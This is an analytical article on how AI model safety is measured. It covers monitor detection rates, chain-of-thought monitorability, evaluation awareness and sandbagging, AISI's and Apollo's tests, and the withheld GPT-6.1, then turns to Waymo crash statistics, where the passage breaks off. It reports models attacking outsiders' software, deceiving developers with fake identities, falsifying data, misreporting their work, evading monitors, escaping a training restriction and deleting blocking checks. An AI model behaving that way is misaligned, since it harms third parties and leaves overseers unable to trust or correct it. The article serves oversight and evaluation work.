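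That comparison can't rule out that a model recognised a test without saying so in its written reasoning. This is a bigger concern for Astra, which tends to write down less of its reasoning. But silent recognition would explain the whole gap only if Astra had recognised the simulation, and behaved better as a result, in about half of the tasks where it would otherwise have misbehaved. OpenAI also found that the models reasoned about grading or monitoring almost exactly as often in the simulation as in real use, which suggests that they mostly took the simulation for ordinary work. AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran separate tests of Astra, but evaluation awareness makes those results harder to interpret too.

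### Whether the monitor caught both models equally often

The number of flags depends on how often the monitor recognises misbehaviour as well as on how often it occurs. If a model commits $A$ serious acts and the monitor detects a share $d$ of them, it raises $F = Ad$ flags, leaving false alarms aside. For two models,

$$\frac{F_{\text{new}}}{F_{\text{old}}} = \frac{A_{\text{new}}}{A_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}}}.$$

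The monitor could flag Astra less often than Sol even if both models committed the same number of serious acts, because it might detect a smaller share of Astra's. If it detected 80% of Sol's serious acts but only 40% of Astra's, Sol's 73 flags would represent about 91 acts and Astra's 34 about 85.

OpenAI's own results support this concern. It used the monitor to identify misbehaviour in the replay from each model's chain of thought, and it found that Astra's chain of thought revealed less than Sol's. Astra's reasoning was shorter, was more often empty or nearly empty, and tended to omit the evidence that a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, the difference largely disappeared in several tests, but it remained in a test of destructive actions, which are a typical severity-3 offence.

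Sol's destructive actions may also have been unusually easy to detect. According to the GPT-5.6 card, a monitor that read only the chain of thought was much better at detecting such actions by Sol than by GPT-5.5, because Sol described its planned deletions more explicitly. OpenAI noted that this made the actions easier to observe, not necessarily more frequent. Likewise, if a successor describes such actions less, it does not necessarily take fewer of them. False alarms could further bias the comparison against Sol. In a test with impossible coding tasks, a monitor wrongly flagged Sol for cheating because Sol's reasoning contained suspicious steps, such as hacks that it later undid.

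Other findings suggest that the difference in detection was smaller than in the example. OpenAI mentions only the chain of thought in describing the replay, but elsewhere in the card it says that its production monitor also reads the agent's actions and their results. If the replay used that monitor, the commands would show that a database had been deleted, whatever the model wrote in its chain of thought. When researchers instructed Astra to attack an off-limits server, a monitor that read its reasoning, actions and results caught every successful attack. A monitor that read only the reasoning also caught them all, as long as Astra had not been told about the monitor. However, these attacks were blatant, and across OpenAI's wider set of tests, even monitors that read all three generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

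Differences in detection could explain the whole gap in serious flags only if the monitor caught Sol's serious acts at more than twice the rate it caught Astra's. If it caught 80% of Sol's and 60% of Astra's, Astra would still have committed about 38% fewer. Differences in detection could more easily explain the 30% fall in milder flags, because a smaller difference would be enough and because some of those flags concern behaviour, such as concealing uncertainty, that a monitor can hardly recognise without seeing the reasoning.

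A second replay gives some indirect evidence on whether Astra's lower rate of serious flags reflects better behaviour or weaker detection. On 22 September, OpenAI added results for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family as Astra. GPT-6 Sol received 42 serious flags on 50,319 tasks, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a ratio of 0.64 with an interval of about 0.43 to 0.94. OpenAI had also tested how well the models could control their chain of thought when told to, for example by alternating capital and small letters. With reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Sol followed such instructions 23% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16% and Astra 61%. GPT-6 Sol thus received fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol despite having little more control over its reasoning, but the drop was smaller than Astra's. This would fit a real improvement across the family combined with some loss of detection for Astra,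 but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The most direct check would be to remove the reasoning from both models' turns and rerun the monitor on the actions alone. If the ratio of serious flags stayed near 0.47, less revealing reasoning could not explain it. Williams and colleagues removed the reasoning when they replayed a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Their forecasts of misaligned behaviour were wrong by an average factor of 3.1 without the reasoning and 2.5 when the grader could read it, a difference that could be due to chance. However, chat is a much simpler setting than coding with tools.

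A monitor that reads only actions would also help estimate how much the original monitor misses. In the following invented example, people have confirmed every flag.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Flags from the original monitor | 73 | 34 |
| Flags from the action-only monitor | 66 | 40 |
| Flagged by both | 60 | 20 |
| Original monitor's estimated detection rate | 60/66 = 91% | 20/40 = 50% |
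| Estimated serious acts | 73/0.91 = 80 | 34/0.50 = 68 |

The new model would then have committed about 15% fewer serious acts, not 53% fewer. The estimate assumes that the two monitors miss acts independently of each other. Both monitors would probably miss subtle acts, so the true totals could be higher.

On the published evidence, Astra probably does take fewer serious unauthorised actions than Sol, but 53% may well overstate the improvement.

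### Mistakes in simulated workplaces

OpenAI also tested the models in realistic office software, including email, messaging, sales and project-management tools. It counted outcomes such as unauthorised payments, which can be detected even if the model writes less about them. The instructions were ambiguous, the permissions were complicated and many items looked alike, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran each model with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default. This policy tells the model when to stop and ask for approval, for example before some purchases.

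| Harmful outcome, % | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Service disruption | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
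| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Restriction circumvented | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Astra's overall rate is about 80% lower than Sol's without the policy and about 60% lower with it. The second comparison is closer to what users will experience. The policy alone reduced Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0%. An organisation that still runs Sol without such instructions could add them and get about two-thirds of the improvement it would get from switching to Astra with the policy.

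The policy made no such difference to Astra's handling of data. Astra sent data where it should not go in 4.3% of tests without the policy and 4.5% with it, so this row matters more than the overall 3.0% to a company that handles confidential records. The table does not give the number of tests, so readers cannot tell whether small differences, such as 0.3% against 1.0% for service disruption, are due to chance. The rates are far higher than those in the replay because OpenAI designed these tests to provoke mistakes, so they do not predict how often Astra would make mistakes in ordinary office work.

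### Tests made from an older model's failures

Difficult tests often start as a collection of tasks that existing models got wrong. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old and a new model each fail 100 of 1,000 tasks, and they have 20 of those failed tasks in common. On a test made of the old model's 100 failures, the new model would pass 80 and the old model none, even though both fail equally often across the full set.

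| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 820 | 80 | 900 |
| Old model fails | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Both models pass 90% of the tasks. If a developer builds a test from the old model's 100 failures, the new model will score 80% and the old one zero. A test built from the new model's failures would give the opposite result. In practice the advantage is usually smaller, because a model can pass some of the tasks it failed on a second attempt, and because two models from the same company tend to share more of their failures.

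OpenAI's jailbreak test shows how large the gap can be. OpenAI instructed attacker models to write prompts that would break the safeguards of earlier GPT models. Sol refused 5.8% of the prompts on high-risk biology, and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected older models to score low on such prompts and that their scores do not represent real traffic. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra's score is good evidence that it resists attacks of this kind. But an attacker that had practised on Astra might do much better.

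Selection may also have affected the tests of whether models respect restrictions. The percentages below are the share of runs each model failed.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Repeating or getting round an action that a second model has blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings | Seeking another way past an access error or similar barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot | Attacking a planted, off-limits server during a very hard cybersecurity task | 55.4% | 0% |
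| Message board | Following improper instructions posted on a simulated board | 52% | 0% |

The last two tests stem from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. They therefore look for behaviour that earlier models had already shown. OpenAI also repeatedly revised the message-board test to bring out the behaviour. If it used Sol to try out the revisions, this would put Sol at a disadvantage.

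OpenAI built the Auto-review and warnings tests after it had finished training Astra, and says it did not construct honeypot environments in training to match the third test. These precautions guard against a model having practised for a test, but a test that is new to both models can still concentrate on the older one's known weaknesses. Astra may have other weaknesses that nobody has yet built a test for.

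Williams and colleagues provide evidence on how well tests made from past failures predict real use. They examined OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which had led earlier models to misbehave. In the 13 cases where a rate of misbehaviour in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these prompts predicted the direction in seven, while the replay predicted it in 12. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not show a change. Another miss made the newer model look worse when it had improved. On prompts about violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers 4.1% of the time and GPT-5 1.8%, but in real conversations the rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to about 20 with GPT-5.1.

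A developer can reduce the bias by running both models on all the candidate tasks and keeping every task that either one fails. In the example, this would give a test of 180 tasks, of which each model fails 100. A random sample of ordinary tasks, like the one in the replay, avoids the bias, but it contains so few serious failures that OpenAI needed 54,218 tasks to find 107 flags.

### Corrections after the launch

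OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, stated without qualification that Astra was better aligned than Sol, citing the replay's "roughly half as many flags". However, it disclosed that Astra had become harder to monitor. The current summary in the system card adds that evaluation awareness limits what the alignment results can show. On 9 September, OpenAI also expanded the card's alignment section to explain which tests it had built after training. In that section, it warned that the absence of failures in a test does not prove that a model is reliable in other settings.

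On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had run them with the wrong configuration. It also published results from updated versions of several alignment tests. Sol tried to get round a block in 7.3% of runs on the new Auto-review test, compared with 5% on the old one, while Astra's rate remained zero. The card now contains both sets of results, so anyone quoting a figure from it needs to specify the test version.

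## Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra and the withheld GPT-6.1

OpenAI let two outside organisations test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. Their findings complicate OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found that Astra attacked outsiders several times as often as Sol in simulated cybersecurity challenges. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data far less often than Sol in a simulated research task, but considered this weak evidence that Astra was well aligned.

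### Unrequested attacks in AISI's simulation

A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people build on, such as an open-source project, so that the harm can spread to its users. After AI agents attempted such attacks on real projects, including once during AISI's own tests in July, AISI built a simulation to see whether Astra would do the same. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, the model works on a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts have failed. It appears to have internet access that somebody left on by mistake, and nobody asks it to attack anyone outside the challenge. Other language models write the replies to its tool calls, so it cannot affect a real system.

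AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. Astra then completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*. During the attacks, Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

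OpenAI's card gives a lower figure for Astra, 12% (60 of 499 runs), when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope. Neither OpenAI nor Help Net Security explains the difference. Chance is an unlikely cause, because even if the 29.2% came from as few as 48 runs (14 of 48), sampling error would rarely produce so large a gap between independent samples. A looser definition of an attack doesn't seem to be the cause either, since the higher figure counts only completed attacks.

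The two figures probably come from different sets of challenges or different settings. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card. Some situations provoked attacks more readily than others, so neither figure is a general rate at which Astra attacks people. For example, if Astra attacked in 40% of runs on challenges that seem impossible and in 5% of runs on the rest, its average would be 12% on a test where a fifth of the challenges seemed impossible and 29% on a test where 69% did.

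The wording of the instructions made more difference than the choice between Astra and Sol. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra's attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. That is a 30-fold reduction (95% interval roughly 7 to 120), whereas Astra's attack rate was less than five times Sol's when the two models were compared. Organisations can therefore probably prevent most such attacks by listing exactly what an agent may access. But one attack in 250 runs is still a lot when the victims are strangers, and written limits only help with boundaries that someone anticipated.

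### Asking permission when nobody is there

Astra considered scope in its reasoning in every run of a subset especially likely to lead to attacks, and it often went out of bounds anyway. It also asked the user for permission to take certain actions in 81% of cases, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did.

No person was there to answer, and an automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. According to OpenAI's card, Astra went ahead after receiving only automated messages in 27% of cases.

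It is better for an agent to ask than not to, but asking protects outsiders only if somebody can refuse. A company that leaves agents to work overnight could set its automatic reply to deny any request beyond the written scope. OpenAI's later advice to developers partly addresses this. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested instructions for the model to stop and ask when the scope of a task changes a lot, and to check before doing anything irreversible or destructive. Developers can also add a tool that lets the model ask the user a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

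In another of AISI's tests, Astra helped with AI safety research at a simulated company. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging the research unprompted and very few in which it refused to help.

### Falsified labels in Apollo's test

Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra in six simulated environments designed to bring out deception and sabotage. In one, a research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, Astra falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs. At the original rate it would have done so in about 34, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference. In response to some follow-up questions about the labels it had falsified, Astra repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

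Apollo did not treat the low rate as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. It had only three days to test Astra, with full access to the model's reasoning on two of them, and Astra often recognised the tests. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra expressed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo could not compare Astra with Sol in this way because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

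A short calculation shows how much awareness could matter. Let $m$ be the measured rate of misbehaviour and $a$ the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. If it never misbehaves in those runs, its rate in the others is

$$r = \frac{m}{1-a}.$$

With $m$ at 0.17% and $a$ at 50.6%, $r$ is 0.34%, which is still about a hundredth of Sol's rate. Awareness would explain the whole gap only if Astra recognised this task in about 99.5% of runs.

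That is more plausible than it sounds, because all 10,000 runs used essentially one task. If something about the task reveals that it is a test, it may do so in almost every run, whether or not Astra mentions it. The runs also measure Astra's behaviour on this task very precisely but provide little evidence of how it would behave on others. Apollo's caution therefore seems right, even though Astra clearly did much better than Sol on this task.

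### How OpenAI and AISI can both be right

OpenAI based its verdict on several of its own tests, including the replay of 54,218 coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. AISI tested for a few kinds of bad behaviour in a situation chosen to provoke them. Astra can do better on ordinary coding and worse on seemingly hopeless security challenges, as the sepsis alert could do well in emergency departments and poorly in intensive care.

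Which model does less harm overall then depends on how often each situation arises. Let $w$ be the share of an organisation's tasks that resemble AISI's challenges, and let $h$ be how many times worse a completed attack is than a typical serious flag. Taking the measured rates at face value, switching from Sol to Astra increases total harm when

$$w\,h\,(0.292-0.063) > (1-w)(0.00135-0.00063).$$

If the two kinds of harm are equally bad, this happens when more than about one task in 320 resembles AISI's challenges. If an attack is 100 times worse, the threshold falls to one in 32,000. A company whose agents only repair web pages may never come near either threshold, while a security firm could easily exceed both.

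The tests also gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI's replay covered a single turn of work that employees had requested, and probably few of those tasks gave the models much reason to attack a stranger's software project. In AISI's simulation, legitimate means had already failed and an illegitimate method appeared to be available.

Even two tests with hard security challenges can rank the models differently. In OpenAI's honeypot test, Sol often attacked the off-limits server and Astra never did. That server was part of the test's own infrastructure, whereas the off-limits target in AISI's test was a project belonging to outsiders. OpenAI also found that Astra often considered, in its reasoning during the honeypot test, whether the task was deliberately impossible. Astra may therefore have suspected a trap, although OpenAI has not shown that this changed its behaviour.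 A security firm would learn little from a single "cyber tests" score that averaged the two results.

The share of runs with a completed attack also depends on capability, because a model must both attempt an attack and be able to finish it. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and Astra completed 73% of its attempts and Sol 16%. The shares of runs with a completed attack would be close to AISI's figures, even though the two models were equally willing to attack.

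GPT-6 Astra is a more capable attacker than Sol. AISI spent five months building its hardest simulated company network, which it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts.

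But greater skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference in AISI's supply-chain results. AISI also counted attempts when it investigated Mythos 5, and Astra made them in several times as many runs as Sol. Some of that difference could reflect skill, since a weaker model may give up before attempting an attack. The cause matters to a developer because a model that has become more willing to attack needs different training, while one that has only become more skilled may need tighter limits on what it can access.

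### Whether Astra would attack outside a simulation

Evaluation awareness may have biased AISI's result in the opposite direction from Apollo's. A model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test of honesty, but worse when it recognises that a network is simulated, because attacking a fictional developer hurts nobody. In its reasoning during AISI's test, Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that its target is simulated, it might never attack a real one, and the 29.2% figure would be much weaker evidence of danger.

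Some evidence supports this reading. According to the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Украина, OpenAI has found that models which reason a lot about how somebody will grade or monitor them were more likely to respect warnings in real work than in similar tests. Such tests may therefore make these models look worse than they are.

AISI replies that models can be wrong about what is real. In earlier incidents, models from other developers claimed that parts of their environment were simulated and then attacked real targets. If an agent attacks whenever it decides its target is fictional, its safety depends on how well it can tell fictional targets from real ones. AISI therefore considers it possible that Astra would behave this way outside a simulation, and names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results.

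Giving the model different evidence about its target might settle the question, which more runs of the same simulation can't do. AISI gave Mythos 5 added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person, and Mythos 5 still attacked. If Astra stopped attacking as the evidence of real victims grew stronger, that would support the reassuring interpretation. AISI had started follow-up experiments on the effect of simulation awareness by the time OpenAI published the card.

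In the meantime, OpenAI's normal safeguards should block such attacks. AISI says sandboxing (confining an agent to a closed environment) and monitoring may also be necessary, but could become less reliable as models get better at escaping sandboxes and harder to oversee.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September after its own safety tests. The new version was less prone to what Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called "laziness", or slacking off when a task gets difficult. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling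 users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

The trade-off Jain described could arise because a more persistent agent meets more barriers. Suppose an agent improperly gets round a barrier 2% of the time. If it gives up at the first barrier, it will misbehave in 2% of difficult tasks. If it keeps trying and meets three barriers, it will misbehave in about 6%, although its chance of misbehaving at each barrier is the same. A developer that makes an agent more persistent therefore has to make it more careful at each barrier to keep the overall rate from rising.

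This can't be the whole explanation for GPT-6.1, because an agent can persist without misreporting its work. Rai writes that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Neither Rai nor Mint gives failure rates, so it is unclear how far short of OpenAI's standard the model fell.

In 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o update because users liked it, despite some testers' unease. By contrast, OpenAI had tests for the qualities that got worse in GPT-6.1, and it withheld the model because of those results, despite an improvement that customers would have noticed.

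### GPT-6.2 compared with GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card's main comparisons with GPT-6 Astra.

| Quality | GPT-6.2 compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most alignment tests, especially of agents' work | Similar |
| Reporting of known obstacles | Both new models leave them out more often |
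| Resistance to jailbreaks | Worse in early tests; OpenAI then adjusted when the models refuse |
| Evaluation awareness | More signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Monitoring of the chain of thought | GPT-6.2 Astra evades it better in some tests |

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that OpenAI is investigating why the models omit obstacles. The new Astra is also a more capable attacker, succeeding in 53.5% of attempts in a test using recently disclosed browser vulnerabilities, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions in response and acknowledges that this makes the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

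The omissions matter most for calibrated trust, because users often decide whether to check an agent's work by reading its report. Suppose an agent runs into an obstacle that spoils the result in 100 of 1,000 tasks. If it mentions 90 of these obstacles, 910 reports list no problems, and 10 of those (1.1%) are wrong. If a new version mentions only 80, the share is 20 of 920, or 2.2%. The agent fails as often as before, but reports that list no problems are now about twice as likely to be wrong. In the first section's example, where checking is worthwhile above an error rate of 2%, users would have to start checking all of them.

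Reporting was also one of the areas where GPT-6.1 fell short. The published results compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 rather than with the withheld GPT-6.1, so they don't show how much of GPT-6.1's problem OpenAI fixed before releasing GPT-6.2.

Thezvi argues that similar scores are a sign of falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the real challenges to become harder. The formula from Apollo's test shows how scores could stay similar while behaviour gets worse. Suppose two versions each misbehave in 3% of test runs, and neither misbehaves when it recognises the test. If the old version recognises the test in 10% of runs and the new one in 30%, they misbehave in 3.3% and 4.3% of the runs where they don't recognise it. An increase in awareness alone cannot show whether GPT-6.2 fits this pattern, because that depends on how awareness affects its behaviour.

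A model that recognises a test could also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on some of OpenAI's biology tests, and thezvi suspects that it recognised them and held back. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model weak at devising threats. Sandbagging could produce this mix of results, but so could ordinary differences between the tests.

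### What tests, monitoring and audits can each show

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, describes how the company combines three kinds of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which AI agents try to make a model misbehave.

Fixed tests present the same known problems to every model. They are useful for comparing versions, finding regressions and checking whether a repair worked. AISI's supply-chain test is one of these, since AISI built it from earlier incidents. It can show that Astra attacks more often than Sol in that situation, but it can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. AISI says that finding such failures in advance is an urgent and unsolved technical problem.

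Monitoring can reveal behaviour that no test designer thought of. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese summary of the article, describes a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack. The agent treated the instruction as covering monitoring notifications too, and disabled security alerts. Monitoring also shows how often a behaviour occurs in practice, if the monitor recognises it.

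However, monitoring finds a failure only once it is under way. On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training without internet access got round the restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Rare failures can also take a long time to appear. By the $3/n$ rule, a monitor would have to cover about 300,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 100,000.

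Replaying past tasks with a new model, as OpenAI did for Astra, can give an earlier warning. OpenAI's article treats replays as part of understanding how a model behaves in use. Replays still have some of the same weaknesses as tests.

Adversarial audits are meant to find failures that are too rare or unusual for the other methods to detect. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI's audits found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, deleting checks that blocked them, and inventing substitute data without telling the user. An audit can show that a model is capable of such behaviour, but not how common it is. For example, if a model invents data 30% of the time in a situation an auditor has found, users will encounter invented data in three tasks per million if that situation arises once in 100,000 tasks, or three per thousand if it arises once in 100.

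An audit that finds nothing is also hard to interpret because the result depends on the auditor's methods, access and resources, as РБК-Украина notes. GPT-6.2 would pass more easily if the auditor relied mainly on its chain of thought.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Whether a new version is better or worse on a known problem | Unknown problems; how often the known one arises in use |
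| Monitoring | What happens in real work, and how often | Anything the monitor misses; failures too rare to have occurred yet |
| Replay of past tasks | How two versions would handle the same ordinary work | Effects of the simulation; work unlike the recorded tasks |
| Adversarial audits | That a particular failure is possible | How common it is; what a better auditor would have found |

The methods are most useful in sequence. An audit or a real incident identifies a failure to build a fixed test around, and monitoring shows how often users encounter the situation. For Astra's supply-chain attacks, AISI has supplied the comparison, but there is still no estimate of how often users put Astra in such a position, so $w$ in the earlier inequality is unknown. The work also has to be repeated for each release because, as OpenAI acknowledges, evidence that justified trust in one generation of models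 may not be enough for a more capable one.

To check this evidence themselves, outside evaluators need more access than Apollo had in September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people there for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Records of training and internal use should be less affected by evaluation awareness than another three days of tests.

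Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but notes that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI will choose which models and training data Apollo sees. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect what readers can judge.

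## Waymo's software fix for stopped school buses

Outsiders can check a driverless taxi more easily than a language model, because it works on public roads, where police officers and cameras catch some of its mistakes. Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. On average, its cars crash far less often than human drivers. In autumn 2025, however, they began illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo updated the software that November, but more incidents followed.

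### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo counts crashes per million miles, using only miles driven with no human driver in the car. Its cars had driven 271.3 million such miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data page. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and official estimates of traffic in the same areas, and matching them with Waymo's takes several steps.

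The first is to count the same kinds of crash. Waymo has to report even trivial contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, while human drivers often don't report a scratched bumper. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore bases its main comparison on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag.

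Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive. It excludes freeways and weights each part of a city by its share of Waymo's driving. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. A Waymo rate of 3 would then be 40% below the benchmark, even though it equals the human average for the city.

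Finally, Waymo counts its vehicles that crash, so the figure for human drivers must count vehicles too. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Using the first figure would make human drivers look over 40% safer than they are.

The table gives the results. The crash counts are derived from Waymo's published differences. The intervals are calculated as if the human rates were exact, which makes little difference when those rates are based on billions of miles.

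| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The reduction varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 404. In front-to-rear collisions, which include those where someone else hits the Waymo from behind, they had 88 against an expected 169. Results for single cities can be much less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

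The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. The main one, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier paper, covering 7.1 million miles, found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes. The estimate has hardly changed since then, although Waymo's mileage has grown 38-fold.

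### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that the benchmark is too easy. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or in old cars, and a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want a different comparison. Waymo replies that the average is what its cars replace, and that nobody can calculate a separate rate for sober drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk. The objection is reasonable but probably can't overturn the result. Even if careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than theirs.

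Critics also question Waymo's correction for unreported human crashes. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. The estimate is national and may not fit these cities. But without the correction, human drivers would be expected to have about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%. The other two rows of the table don't include this correction.

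Waymo employs the researchers who make the comparison, so outside checks are useful. Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, has done its own. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval roughly 59% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there were few crashes, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. These figures cover all police-reportable crashes, so they can differ from Waymo's figures for injuries. The check isn't fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage.

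*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes in general, they should make up a smaller share of the total. The paper finds the same pattern as Waymo's studies, though the mix can't show how often the cars crash.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two further limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, so the results don't cover freeway driving. The cars also often drive empty, so a collision puts fewer people at risk. This could explain part of the fall in injuries, but not the 93% fall in injury crashes with pedestrians, who are at risk whether or not the car has passengers.

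More driving alone can answer the objection about deaths. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider catastrophic crashes too rare to judge from the existing data. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average about 2.7 over Waymo's 271 million miles, and an equally dangerous fleet would have none about 7% of the time. Even a record of no fatal crashes would therefore be weak evidence about deaths specifically, and Waymo's page combines deaths with serious injuries.

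None of these outcomes measures whether a car stays stopped for a school bus. Illegal passes don't appear in the table, however many there are, unless the car hits someone.

### What the cars did

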